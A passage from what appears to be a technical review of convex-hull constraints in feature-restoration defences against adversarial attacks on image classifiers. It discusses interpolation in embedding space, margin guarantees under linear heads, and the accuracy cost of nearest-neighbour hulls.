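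Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the mathematics but argues that Balestriero and colleagues measured the hull in the wrong space. For example, the point halfway along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.71, 0.71). It is between the two ends in angle, since 45° is between 0° and 90°. But the convex hull of the ends is the straight line joining them, which passes through (0.5, 0.5) and touches the arc only at the ends.

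To find the equivalent of the angle in a real network, Bonnasse-Gahot trained autoencoders on the last hidden layer of small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The layer had 128 units, and the autoencoders compressed its output to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then rebuilt it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the classifier to work as well on the rebuilt features as on the originals. In these smaller spaces, nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 16 numbers about half did.

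Compressing data can make points appear to lie inside the hull of other points when they don't. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and drew them in two dimensions using eight popular visualization methods. In the drawings, many corners looked surrounded by others. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is more convincing than such a drawing because his accuracy check showed that the compressed numbers kept the information the classifier needed.

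The two sides agree about the original embedding space, which is where the proof for linear heads applies. Moving the hull to the compressed space loses that proof, because the decoder that rebuilds the embedding is non-linear. In the quarter-circle example, suppose a linear head gives class y the margin

m(h) = 1.2 − h₁ − h₂

Both ends have a margin of 0.2, so the head assigns them to class y. The point at 45° is midway between them in angle, but its margin is −0.21, so the head assigns it to another class. A designer can choose a hull that contains most natural features or one that guarantees the class under a linear head, but these results don't show how to build a hull that does both.

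Bonnasse-Gahot also found that hull membership predicts accuracy poorly, even in the compressed space. In the 16-number version, where about half the images fall inside the hull, distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor of correct classification. Points outside the hull but near a training image were usually classified correctly, while errors became more common with distance even inside the hull. The effect of hull membership varied between networks and datasets. These results favour restorers that move a feature towards nearby examples over those that only bring it inside the hull, as long as the nearby examples come from the right class.

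### What each hull buys

Keeping a repaired feature inside the hull of all the training embeddings limits how extreme it can be. Any linear score of a point in the hull lies between the lowest and highest scores among the training embeddings. This would stop a restorer like IDFR's from lowering its loss by producing ever larger features, but it barely restricts the feature's class, since the hull contains examples of every class.

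The constraint would probably reduce clean accuracy only modestly, though none of these papers measures the effect. Nearly every clean embedding would have to move. If an embedding moves a distance t, its margin over class j changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ · t, so only images with small margins could change class. *Over-parameterization* describes extrapolation as significant but limited in extent, which suggests that t wouldn't be very large.

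A hull built from correctly classified embeddings of one class gives the strongest guarantee under a linear head, because the head assigns every point in it to that class. But the defender has to choose a hull first, which means choosing the class. If the defender takes the hull nearest to the attacked feature, an attack that moves a cat's feature close to the dog hull will produce a repaired feature that is classified as a dog. The constraint guarantees only that the repaired feature matches the chosen class, not that the choice is correct. Clean images are also misclassified whenever the nearest hull is the wrong one. Mustafa and colleagues lost 0.35 points on clean CIFAR-10 images, but that figure doesn't measure these errors, because their network encourages compact regions during training and doesn't force features into them afterwards.

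A hull built from nearest neighbours doesn't require choosing a single class in advance. If a linear head classifies all the neighbours correctly, an attacker can't change the result by altering the neighbours' weights, and has to change which images the search returns. If the head classifies only some of the neighbours correctly, the limit of a/(a + b) applies to the weight of the others.

This guarantee reduces clean accuracy the most. The convex hull of ten neighbours has at most nine dimensions, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point almost never lies in a hull when there are more dimensions than points. RaCNN therefore has to replace almost every clean feature with a different one, which helps explain why it lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet.

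To turn the neighbour guarantee into robustness, a defender would have to show that no permitted perturbation changes the neighbours. If an attack can move the feature used for the search by at most λ, the distance to each stored image changes by at most λ. The ten nearest images therefore stay the same if the eleventh is more than 2λ further away than the tenth. Even in the adversarially trained VGG-16, PGD at ε = 8 moved the last convolutional layer's features by 0.66 times their size. The gap between the tenth and eleventh neighbours would therefore have to be more than 1.3 times the size of the feature, but in a large collection of images the two distances are usually almost equal.
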